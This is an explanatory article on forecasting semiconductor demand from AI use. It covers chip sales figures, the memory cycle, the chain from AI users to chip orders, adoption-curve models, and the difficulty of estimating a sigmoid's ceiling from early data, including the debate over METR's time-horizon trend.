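# Forecasting chip demand from AI use: adoption curves, usage per user and the semiconductor supercycle

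## Chip spending, AI usage and the chain that links them

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, which now account for a large part of the world's semiconductor spending. One way to forecast that spending is to estimate how many people and firms use AI, how much computing each of them consumes, and how many chips it takes to serve them. The number of users usually follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. This familiar shape makes the method look attractive, but the forecast also depends on several other quantities that link users to chip orders, and most of them have no such shape. Chip makers need these forecasts because they must decide on factories years before the demand arrives. Cloud companies, electricity suppliers and investors face similar problems.

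### What the chips do and who buys them

An AI language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, a computer multiplies long lists of numbers by those parameters. An accelerator is a chip specialised for that arithmetic. It performs thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor performs a handful. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, originally built for video-game graphics. Google designs its own, called the TPU.

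Companies use accelerators both for training, which sets a model's parameters from large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference grows with use, but training depends on developers' ambitions and funding, so a company can double its training budget in a year when its user numbers don't grow.

DRAM is the working memory in every phone, laptop and server. It holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted right beside the accelerator, where it can send the chip far more data per second. A rough calculation shows why AI needs it. For a simple model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each, the accelerator has to read all 100 gigabytes to write one token for one user. Memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second allows 20 such reads, so that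 user gets at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the accelerator does the arithmetic. Operators get more tokens from each read by serving many users at once, but memory speed still strongly affects how many tokens a chip can produce.

The largest buyers of accelerators are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They use the chips in their own products and rent them to AI developers. Smaller cloud firms, governments and companies with their own data centres buy most of the rest. HBM goes mainly to the firms that design accelerators, which build it into their products. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and most of the ordinary DRAM in phones and laptops. AI data centres and phone makers therefore compete for the same three companies' output.

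### The size of the market

The standard chip sales figures come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation that chip companies founded in 1986. According to its Japanese council (WSTS日本協議会, 2026), WSTS has 50 member companies, and its totals cover sales by chip makers to third parties, including electronics manufacturers and trading houses, recorded in the region where the sale takes place. A chip sold in Japan and shipped abroad inside a machine counts as a Japanese sale, so the regional figures don't reliably show where data centres are. The public tables also have no separate line for AI. Accelerators fall under "logic", together with many chips unrelated to AI, and HBM falls under "memory".

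WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) reports world semiconductor sales of $795.6 billion for 2025. WSTS's December 2026 forecast puts sales at $1.8032 trillion for 2026 and $2.5986 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The 2026 figure is more than double the 2025 one and about $290 billion above WSTS's June forecast. Memory accounts for nearly four fifths of the increase over 2025. WSTS expects sales to grow by another $795 billion in 2027, as much as the whole market in 2025.

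Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Two thirds of the 2026 total is recorded sales. Chip makers sold $702 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). They sold $517.7 billion in the third quarter, according to figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, cited in Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). To reach the forecast total, they would need to sell about $583 billion in the fourth quarter, 13 per cent more than in the third, when sales grew by 24 per cent.

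The 2027 total is entirely a forecast, but a less bold one than its 44 per cent growth suggests. If sales stayed flat through 2027 at their level in the fourth quarter of 2026, the year would total about $2.3 trillion, which would account for two thirds of the forecast increase over 2026. Much of the forecast therefore depends on the volumes and prices of late 2026 holding. The forecasters work in the industry themselves. They are market researchers from WSTS's member companies, who meet each May and November to pool what they know.

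The research firm Gartner (2026) separately puts 2025 chip revenue at $809.0 billion, within 2 per cent of the WSTS figure. In August it forecast $1.56 trillion for 2026, close to the June WSTS forecast and well below the December one. Gartner also estimates the share from AI data centres, which the WSTS tables do not show. It attributes 36.5 per cent of 2026 chip revenue to them, or roughly $570 billion. A forecast based on AI use can directly predict only that portion. AI use affects the rest through prices, since a memory shortage that begins in data centres also raises what phone and laptop makers pay.

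### The normal cycle and the disputed supercycle

Chip sales have always moved in waves because adding supply takes so long. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes two years or more to build and equip. When demand jumps, output cannot keep up, and prices rise steeply because buyers would rather pay more than leave an otherwise finished product waiting for one part. Some buyers order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers, to secure a share. Seeing high prices and full order books, manufacturers all build new factories at about the same time. The factories then open together, the surplus orders disappear, and prices collapse. Since most of a factory's cost is already spent, its owner keeps producing as long as the price covers materials, power and labour, which prolongs the glut. Investment stops, demand slowly catches up, and the next shortage begins.

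Memory sales swing more than those of other chips because one maker's standard DRAM chip can usually replace another's and buyers choose on price. Sales fell by more than a quarter in 2023. The table accompanying WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) shows them rising by 79.3 per cent in 2024, from about $92 billion to $165.5 billion. They reached $230 billion in 2025.

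Two stages of the cycle, rising prices and investment in new factories, are visible in 2026. In April, Gartner (2026) expected DRAM prices to rise by 125 per cent over the year. At that rate, a manufacturer that shipped no additional memory would still more than double its revenue, so record sales need not mean record chip production. SEMI, the trade association for the chip-manufacturing supply chain, forecast in July that sales of chip-making equipment would reach $165.9 billion in 2026 and a record $229 billion in 2028. It is still unclear whether the glut will arrive, or when.

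People who doubt that a downturn will come soon speak of a supercycle, a rise in chip sales that is longer and larger than usual. The word comes from commodity markets, where it describes price movements that last for decades. It was common in the trade press by mid-2026, and *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (Huang, 2026) is a typical example. By December, WSTS expected sales to pass US$2 trillion in 2027. Those who use the word argue that AI has created a new class of buyer whose needs will keep growing after the current shortage ends. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for more than 53 per cent of chip revenue by 2030 and calls the change "a structural shift in where semiconductor value is created".

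Sceptics answer that the word "supercycle" turns up in most memory booms. Analysts used it often in 2017 and 2018, before memory sales fell by about a third in 2019. Sceptics also note that much of the present rise comes from higher prices, which can fall faster than factories can close. The dispute is now over how long the boom will last, not how large it is, and sales figures can't settle that. Chip shares can also fall when sales are strong. SIA reported on 3 November that September sales were 146.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the PHLX index of chip shares fell 12.25 per cent two days later. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) rightly cautions that this sequence doesn't establish a connection. Still, share prices depend on expected profits in later years, and record September sales reveal little about those.

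### From users to spending

A forecast based on use tries to get at those later years by deriving demand for chips from what people do with them. The derivation has four steps:

- tokens = users × tokens per user
- capacity needed = tokens × computing per token ÷ utilisation
- orders = growth in capacity + replacement
- spending = orders × price

Adoption is the number or share of people or firms that use AI at all, and usage intensity is the number of tokens per user in a given period. Utilisation is the share of a chip's potential output that it delivers. It stays well below 100 per cent because requests bunch at certain hours and operators keep some capacity spare. Capacity needed refers to the installed base, which is all the chips in service at a given time. Orders are the chips bought in a period, either to enlarge the installed base or to replace old ones.

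An example with invented numbers shows the steps. One billion people each use 5 million tokens a year, or 5,000 trillion in total. An accelerator can produce 1,000 tokens a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, which gives about 12.5 billion tokens a year, so the service needs 400,000 accelerators. The next year the number of users grows by a fifth, each user consumes twice as many tokens, and better software cuts the computing per token by a third. The service now needs 1.2 × 2 × ⅔ = 1.6 times as many accelerators, or 640,000. The operator buys 240,000 for growth and another 80,000 to replace a fifth of the old ones. At $30,000 each, the 320,000 chips cost $9.6 billion.

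Errors multiply along this chain, just as growth factors do. If a forecaster overestimates four links by a factor of 1.5 each, the result is about five times too high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). A forecast of $100 billion would then mean a true figure of about $20 billion. If the forecaster had underestimated the links by the same factor, the true figure would be about $500 billion. An error of 1.5 times is modest for a quantity such as tokens per user, which can double within a year.

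A fivefold error requires all four errors to be in the same direction. If each link is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, and the errors are independent, they cancel exactly in 6 cases out of 16, leave the forecast wrong by 2.25 times in 8, and produce the fivefold error in 2. Real errors are seldom independent. A forecaster who underestimates how useful AI will become is likely to set users, tokens per user and the price of scarce chips all too low. Other errors offset each other. For example, when computing per token falls faster than expected, tokens become cheaper and people may use more of them.

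The third step can make matters worse because it takes the difference between two stocks. If each user in the example consumes 1.5 times as much in the second year instead of twice as much, capacity needs to reach only 480,000 accelerators, and orders come to 80,000 for growth plus 80,000 for replacement. Usage per user that is a quarter lower than forecast therefore halves orders.

An adoption curve informs one of these quantities directly and says little or nothing about the others.

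| Quantity | What determines it | What a curve of users contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How far and how fast AI spreads | The forecast itself, if the ceiling is right |
| Tokens per user | The tasks people give to AI, and how much software works on their behalf | A hint, if late adopters use less than early ones |
| Computing per token | Size of the model, efficiency of chips and software | Nothing |
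| Utilisation | Timing of requests, spare capacity | Nothing |
| Growth in capacity | Change in all of the above, and what buyers expect | Part of the timing: near the ceiling, new users add little |
| Replacement | How long old chips remain worth running | Nothing |
| Price | Shortage or glut, and the makers' margins | Very little |

The chain also leaves out training, which needs a separate estimate that is added to capacity in the second step. It also ties orders to current use, but buyers order chips for the demand they expect a year or two ahead. A hyperscaler that expects rapid growth will buy chips before the users arrive, and it can cut orders while use is still rising if it lowers its forecast.

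## How many people and firms use AI, and how adoption curves are drawn

The number of users is the first quantity in the chain and the easiest to find figures for. Economists and market researchers have long drawn adoption curves for products such as hybrid maize, television sets and mobile phones, mostly with one of three formulas.

### Three adoption curves

Write N for the number of users at time t and L for the ceiling. The logistic curve follows from one assumption about new users per unit of time, written dN/dt:

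- dN/dt = k × N × (1 − N/L)

Here k is the growth rate at the very start, and (1 − N/L) is the share of eventual users who have not yet adopted. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which each user shows the product to one resident a month, picked at random, and everyone who sees it adopts it. With 10 users, almost every demonstration reaches someone new, so the total nearly doubles in a month. With 500 users, half the demonstrations reach people who already have the product, and the other half produce 250 new users. With 900, only 90 people join. Imitation speeds growth up at first because more users mean more demonstrations. Later the town runs out of non-users, and growth slows to nothing. The result is an S shape:

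- N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The date t₀ is the inflection point, when half the eventual users have adopted. Adoption grows fastest then, at kL/4 per unit of time, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

The Gompertz curve takes its name from Benjamin Gompertz, a British actuary who devised it in 1825 to describe death rates. It has no such symmetry:

- dN/dt = c × N × ln(L/N)
- N(t) = L × e^(−e^(−c(t − t₀)))

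On a Gompertz curve, the percentage growth rate shrinks by a constant proportion in each period, which c sets. The inflection point, where the product gains users fastest, comes at L/e, about 37 per cent of the ceiling, and the curve then approaches the ceiling slowly. If a product gains users fastest when it has 500 million of them, the ceiling is 1 billion on a logistic curve and about 1.36 billion on a Gompertz curve.

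Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published the third formula in 1969. He split the reasons for adopting in two:

- dN/dt = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

The market size m is the same quantity as the ceiling, and (m − N) is the number of people who have not yet adopted. Some of them adopt because of advertising or press coverage, at a rate p that stays the same however many users there are. Others imitate existing users, at a rate that rises with the share who already use the product, and q measures how strong that effect is. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with k = q. A positive p lets the Bass curve grow from zero users, which a logistic curve cannot do.

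If p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year, the adoption rate starts at 3 per cent of the market a year. It peaks at 11.6 per cent after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about six years, when 46 per cent have adopted. By the time 90 per cent have adopted, it has fallen to 3.9 per cent.

Bass built his model for first purchases of durable goods, where a household that buys a television permanently counts as an adopter. AI companies instead publish the number of people active in a given week or month, which can fall as people lose interest. All three formulas also assume a fixed maximum number of adopters, though a better product can raise it. It may also be impossible to estimate that maximum from early data.

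### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the longest series of weekly user counts. The counts below come from TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, with OpenAI's two latest counts added.

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous count |
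|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 20 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 25 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 17 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | more than 100 million |
| Early December 2026 | 1.2 billion | about zero |

Up to August 2026 the series looks like an S-curve that passed its steepest point in 2025. The September figure doesn't fit that curve, because ChatGPT would have had to gain 200 million users within two months, after taking about six months to gain the previous 100 million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the number as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could cover more products than the earlier counts and may explain part of the jump. OpenAI had already pooled its products once that summer, when its announcement of a billion active users included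 Codex, its programming agent (CTV News, 2026). The December figure comes from a press briefing at which OpenAI also said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

Averaging from February to December smooths out the oddity and gives about 33 million new users a month. That is slower than in 2025, especially in percentage terms. The user base grew by 125 per cent in the year to February 2026 and by a third in the next nine months.

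OpenAI did not foresee the slowdown. It had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but The Information reported on 28 July 2026 that it was only then close. ChatGPT had between 800 and 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so the target was 11 to 25 per cent too high. OpenAI had better data than anyone outside the company, but its target was also an ambition, which tends to push such numbers up. An error of this size is still small compared with the errors that can enter at later steps in a forecast of chip demand.

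### Other assistants and the problem of adding them up

Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and more than a billion a year later, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The total rose 54 per cent over the year but only about 5 per cent in the last three months. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025 and has not updated the total since. Anthropic publishes no user count, but the market research firm Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to The News in Data.

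These figures can't be added together to get the number of AI users, because many people use several assistants and a monthly count includes people a weekly count would miss. Companies also choose their own definitions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower applied one method to every app in May 2026 and estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google's own figure was 900 million. Meta AI's figure is even harder to interpret because Meta placed the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, where people can activate it by accident.

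### Comparison with earlier technologies

AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares it with household technologies in the United States. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of households, and the telephone took about six. Later inventions tended to spread faster, and the trend line Epoch AI fitted implied that a technology launched in 2022 would need about 8 years to reach 10 per cent of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30 per cent. ChatGPT had 10 per cent of the population as weekly users in just under two years and 30 per cent about six months later.

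The comparison is not exact, since Epoch AI compared individuals who open a free website with households that own a device. Its sample also left out technologies that never reached 70 per cent adoption. But the gap is so wide that neither problem changes the result. ChatGPT spread faster in large part because its users already owned a phone or computer with an internet connection, while electricity companies had to string wires to each house.

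Social media apps are a closer comparison. The News in Data reports that ChatGPT reached a billion users 44 months after launch, compared with 49 months for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook. ChatGPT's figure is also the strictest, because it counts weekly users and the others count monthly users. Meta AI took 20 months and Gemini about 41, but Meta and Google could offer their assistants to people who already used their other products.

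Rapid adoption can raise chip demand early, but a technology that spreads this fast may have few new users left in the countries where it began by the time a new memory factory opens.

### What surveys of adults, workers and firms count

Surveys avoid double counting by asking people directly, but their estimates of the share using AI range from under a fifth to more than two thirds, largely because their definitions of AI use differ.

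Estimates of how many American adults use AI depend on how the question is worded, even within one polling partnership. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports a poll from late 2025 in which 59.8 per cent of men and 54.4 per cent of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. (LLM stands for large language model.) When pollsters asked how often people use AI tools, only 38.9 per cent answered once or twice a week or more. Some people probably remember using a product when they see its name but don't think of themselves as regular users. For forecasting chip demand, the lower figure is a more useful guide to people's habits, though the higher figures are closer to the share of people who generate any tokens at all.

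The polling company Gallup asks American employees about AI at work, and three of its surveys show how answers changed over a year. The figures come from *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) and Gallup's page of current indicators.

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | Growth over the year |
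|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% | 1.2 times |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% | 1.4 times |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% | 1.6 times |

The number of workers who use AI at all grew by less than a fifth, while the number who use it every day grew by more than half. An adoption curve fitted to the number who use AI at all would miss most of this change.

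Adoption by employers is harder to establish. In the second quarter of 2026, 47 per cent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had brought in AI tools, and one in five did not know whether it had (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent did from December 2025 to early May 2026. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter.

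Surveys of firms show lower AI use than surveys of workers, partly because they count a firm of three people the same as one of 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Workers also use AI without their employer's involvement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites another survey, in which about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

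Adoption estimates also depend on which firms are sampled. The investment newsletter scenarica (2026) reports in *Three Years to Everywhere* that a survey of executives put the share of firms using AI at 69 per cent. In 2025, Epoch AI instead used the corporate card statements of customers of the payments company Ramp. Nearly 40 per cent of these businesses were paying for AI, and a simple sigmoid fitted to the data reached about 80 per cent by 2028. Epoch AI acknowledges that Ramp's customers probably adopt new software earlier than most firms.

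The Census series has a break. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounts (Federal Reserve, 2026). A curve fitted across the change would count part of the effect of the new wording as growth. Under the old question, adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen.

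Firms' own forecasts in the Census survey have a decent record. At the start of 2025 about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual adoption matched that. In the survey periods up to May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent planned to do so, a little below the one-quarter share that Fortune reported in December. Firms seem to predict their AI use fairly well six months ahead, but chip makers need forecasts that reach several years further.

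### The same trend from different sources

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that adoption was roughly on trend but that the sources of growth were shifting. ChatGPT's monthly users grew by only 5 per cent between August and November, while Gemini's grew by about 30 per cent. Growth was also moving outside the United States. The share of American registered voters who used AI weekly rose only from 36.5 to 38.9 per cent between June and November, while ChatGPT's daily users in India multiplied by seven over the year. India now has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States.

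"On trend" refers partly to revenue here, which Epoch AI treats as a measure of total use. OpenAI's annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) was growing about 4.3-fold a year. That trend pointed to $21 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure in mid-December was $19 billion. Revenue depends on the number of users, how much they use and what they pay, so it can stay on trend while user growth slows. Extrapolating revenue will work well until one of these factors stops growing and the others don't make up for it.

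### How many doublings are left

If N people use AI now and at most L ever will, the number of users can double log₂(L/N) more times. A tenfold rise in demand takes 3.3 doublings, and any that don't come from new users have to come from more tokens per user.

In late 2025, about 57 per cent of American adults had used an AI tool in the past week. A plausible ceiling is 90 per cent, roughly the share who own a smartphone. At that ceiling, the number of users would grow by a factor of 90/57 = 1.6, or two thirds of one doubling. For total use to rise tenfold, each user would have to consume about 6.3 times as much.

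| Who is counted | Now | Assumed ceiling | Growth left | Doublings left | Rise in use per user needed for a tenfold total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, any AI tool in the past week | 57% | 90% | 1.6 times | 0.7 | 6.3 times |
| US adults, regular weekly use | 39% | 90% | 2.3 times | 1.2 | 4.3 times |
| US businesses, Census count | 25% | 80% | 3.2 times | 1.7 | 3.1 times |
| World, OpenAI's weekly users | 1.2 billion | 4 billion | 3.3 times | 1.7 | 3.0 times |

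The two polls are a year old, so even the low growth figures in the upper rows are probably too high. The research firm eMarketer expects still less growth. Its *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* forecasts that 152.9 million Americans will use generative AI monthly in 2026 and 189.3 million in 2030, a rise of 24 per cent.

The lower rows leave more room for growth, but each overstates how much new users can add. Most businesses that have not adopted AI are small, and more than half of American employees already use it at work. The worldwide ceiling of 4 billion users is about 70 per cent of all adults, which is high given that a quarter of the world's people are not online. The starting point is also too low, because it leaves out everyone who uses only Gemini, Meta AI or a Chinese assistant. Scenarica cites an estimate from Stanford University's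 AI Index that 53 per cent of the world's connected population had adopted generative AI by April 2026. That would be about 3 billion people, most of them presumably occasional users, and the total could then grow by only about a third before reaching the ceiling.

The pace of user growth further limits how much it can add to demand. At 33 million new users a month, OpenAI would need seven years to go from 1.2 to 4 billion. In three years it would roughly double its users. If the new users matched today's average use, they would supply one ninth of the increase in a tenfold rise in demand, and people who adopt late may well use less. Almost all the rest would depend on how many tokens each user consumes, including those that software agents generate for them.

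## Estimating the ceiling of a sigmoid from early data

The ceilings in the previous section came from outside the usage data. The 90 per cent for American adults, for example, was roughly the share who own a smartphone. Estimating a ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the user counts works badly while a technology is still spreading fast, because the ceiling has almost no effect on the early part of the curve.

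### Why early growth reveals so little

With y for the number of users and y′ for its growth per unit of time, the logistic equation from the previous section reads:

- y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

On a logistic curve, y grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is close to zero. The ceiling affects this rate only through y/L, which is tiny at the start. If a service has 5 million users, its growth rate is 0.95k with a ceiling of 100 million users and 0.995k with a ceiling of 1 billion. A tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the growth rate here by less than 5 per cent.

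| Users | Growth rate if the ceiling is 100 million | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1 billion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.99k | 0.999k | 0.9% |
| 5 million | 0.95k | 0.995k | 4.7% |
| 10 million | 0.90k | 0.99k | 10% |
| 25 million | 0.75k | 0.975k | 30% |
| 50 million | 0.50k | 0.95k | 90% |

The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate k from the same counts, and a small change in k can offset most of the early difference between curves with different ceilings. Suppose a service starts with 2 million users and has a ceiling of 100 million and a k of 0.5 per year. After two years it has 5.26 million users. A second service that also starts with 2 million, but has a ceiling of 1 billion and a k 3 per cent lower, reaches the same number in two years. After one year, the first has 3.255 million users and the second 3.243 million, a difference of less than 0.4 per cent.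 After ten years they have 75 million and 203 million, and after twenty years 100 million and 970 million.

No company publishes user counts that accurate. Rounding alone could put OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users off by 4 per cent.

While y is far below the ceiling L, the logistic curve is almost exactly the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)), where k is the growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point. Doubling L and moving the inflection point later by (ln 2)/k leaves this expression unchanged. Early data can therefore be used to estimate k, but not to distinguish a low ceiling with an early inflection point from a higher ceiling with a later one.

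Statisticians call this a failure of practical identifiability. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model is structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would give a single answer for each parameter, and practically identifiable if the available data do. The logistic curve is structurally identifiable, since three exact observations determine k, L and t₀, but it is not practically identifiable from a few noisy observations of its early part. The paper lists three remedies: more observations, less noise, or knowledge about the parameters from other sources.

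### Slowdowns that leave no early trace

More accurate counts would help estimate the ceiling only if growth follows the logistic equation. A more general version is y′ = k(1 − H(y))y, where H(y) is the drag on growth. The drag is close to zero at the start and reaches 1 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve, it rises in proportion to y.

Three hypothetical services follow the same logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100 million users, until each has 50 million. After that, the drag on the first service's growth keeps rising at the same rate with each new user, and growth stops at 100 million. The drag on the second rises five times as fast, and growth stops at 60 million. The drag on the third rises a tenth as fast, and growth continues to 550 million. All three curves are S-shaped and identical up to 50 million users, so even perfect data up to that point could not distinguish them.

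Such changes of pace are likely with AI. Early users had good internet connections and often office jobs, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how quickly everyone else will adopt it. A curve fitted to early American data, for example, could not have predicted ChatGPT's sevenfold growth in India.

### A simulation

Noise makes the ceiling harder to estimate even when the logistic equation is exactly right. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook generated data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. He then used standard software to estimate the ceiling from 16 points, and planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each stretch of the curve.

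| Latest observation | Share of the ceiling reached by then | Range of estimated ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the inflection point | 12% | None: the software found no solution |
| At the inflection point | 50% | None: the software found no solution |
| After the inflection point | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| Later still | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even with data up to 88 per cent of the ceiling, some estimates were 70 per cent too high. Adding more points from the same early part of the curve did not fix the failed fits, and Cook concluded that a few observations spread along the whole curve are more useful than many from one end.

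The test is harsh on early data because its error of 0.05 is larger than the curve's own value at the start, while errors in real user counts tend to be proportional to the counts. But the ceiling and the inflection point remained uncertain even when one of Cook's readers used 10,000 early observations and mild assumptions about plausible values. As the algebra predicts, a higher ceiling could be offset by a later inflection point. The estimate of the growth rate was accurate, between 0.91 and 1.01 against a true value of 1.

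When a fit to noisy data does produce an answer, it often places the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. The data rule out a bend well before the latest observations, because it would already be visible. They provide no evidence for a bend far in the future, which would have no detectable effect on them yet. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the last few points. If they happen to lie a little below the trend, the best-fitting sigmoid bends there, and the forecaster concludes that growth has just peaked.

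### What outside knowledge adds

A forecaster can add information as a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before looking at the data, but early counts barely change it. For example, a forecaster might think ceilings of 100 million and 1 billion equally likely for a service that began with 2 million users, like the two discussed earlier. She has three yearly counts, each with a typical error of 3 per cent. Even if growth slows exactly as much as the lower ceiling implies, the probability of that ceiling rises only from 50 to 50.1 per cent. Her forecast for later years therefore depends almost entirely on her prior, however well the curve fits.

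The prior therefore needs an independent basis, such as a physical limit or a count of possible buyers. Even a rough limit helps date the slowdown. If a service doubles every year, a ceiling ten times too high makes the estimated inflection point only (ln 10)/k, or 3.3 years, too late, where k is the early exponential growth rate. The number of AI users cannot exceed the number of people online, but other quantities in the chain, such as tokens per user, have no such obvious maximum.

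The best-known forecast built this way is the American geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 forecast of United States oil production. He fitted a bell-shaped production curve to estimates of all the oil the country would ever produce, 150 to 200 billion barrels. The lower estimate put the peak around 1965 and the higher one around 1970, the year production did peak. The method worked because the ceiling came from geology, but the ceiling later rose when hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale. American production passed its 1970 record in 2018.

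In the spring of 2020, many people fitted logistic curves to total COVID-19 cases, and the curves levelled off with the first wave. In a simple epidemic, growth stops when the virus runs out of people to infect. But lockdowns had slowed the virus while most people could still catch it, and cases rose again after governments lifted the restrictions. A pause in AI spending could mislead forecasters in the same way if it came from a shortage of electricity or memory rather than a lack of demand.

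### The dispute over AI capabilities

Forecasters of AI capabilities have argued about the same problem. Those capabilities affect chip demand because more capable models take on longer tasks and use more tokens. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the saying that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", since nothing grows forever, but objects that it does not specify when growth will slow. His examples of forecasters who expected trends to bend too soon include the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and the energy forecasters who underestimated solar power.

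His main example is a curve fitted to measurements of AI ability from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, began publishing in March 2025. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about 4 minutes. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

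In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, only five months before the last model in the data. The sigmoid fit the measurements much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

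Much of that advantage comes from the scale used for fitting. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from 4 to 8 minutes the same weight as one from 4 to 8 hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the few newest and longest horizons dominate the fit. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

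They also propose a reason for a slowdown, which is a better argument than the fitted curve. Their second model treats ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for training models to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in September 2024. They prove that a product of several evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops growing. On this view, progress stays exponential only while breakthroughs keep arriving steadily.

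This second model put the inflection point for the basic technology on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. When METR fitted a sigmoid, the inflection point was far in the future. All three fits used essentially the same measurements, but their estimated inflection points were years apart.

According to Alexander, the next model released after the analysis landed above the single sigmoid. *Position*, a later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, still claims that the inflection point has passed. One model above the curve doesn't prove that growth is exponential, but it does show that a curve can fit past data well and still miss the next data point.

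In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four different models fitted METR's measurements almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. In their dispute with METR, Ge and colleagues likewise wrote that data alone cannot rule out either their two-part model or METR's exponential, and that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. The two curves gave similar projections until about July 2026, then diverged.

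### The rule of equal remaining life

Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to forecast when a trend will end. When that understanding is missing, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Counting the current era of AI progress from 2019, he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two.

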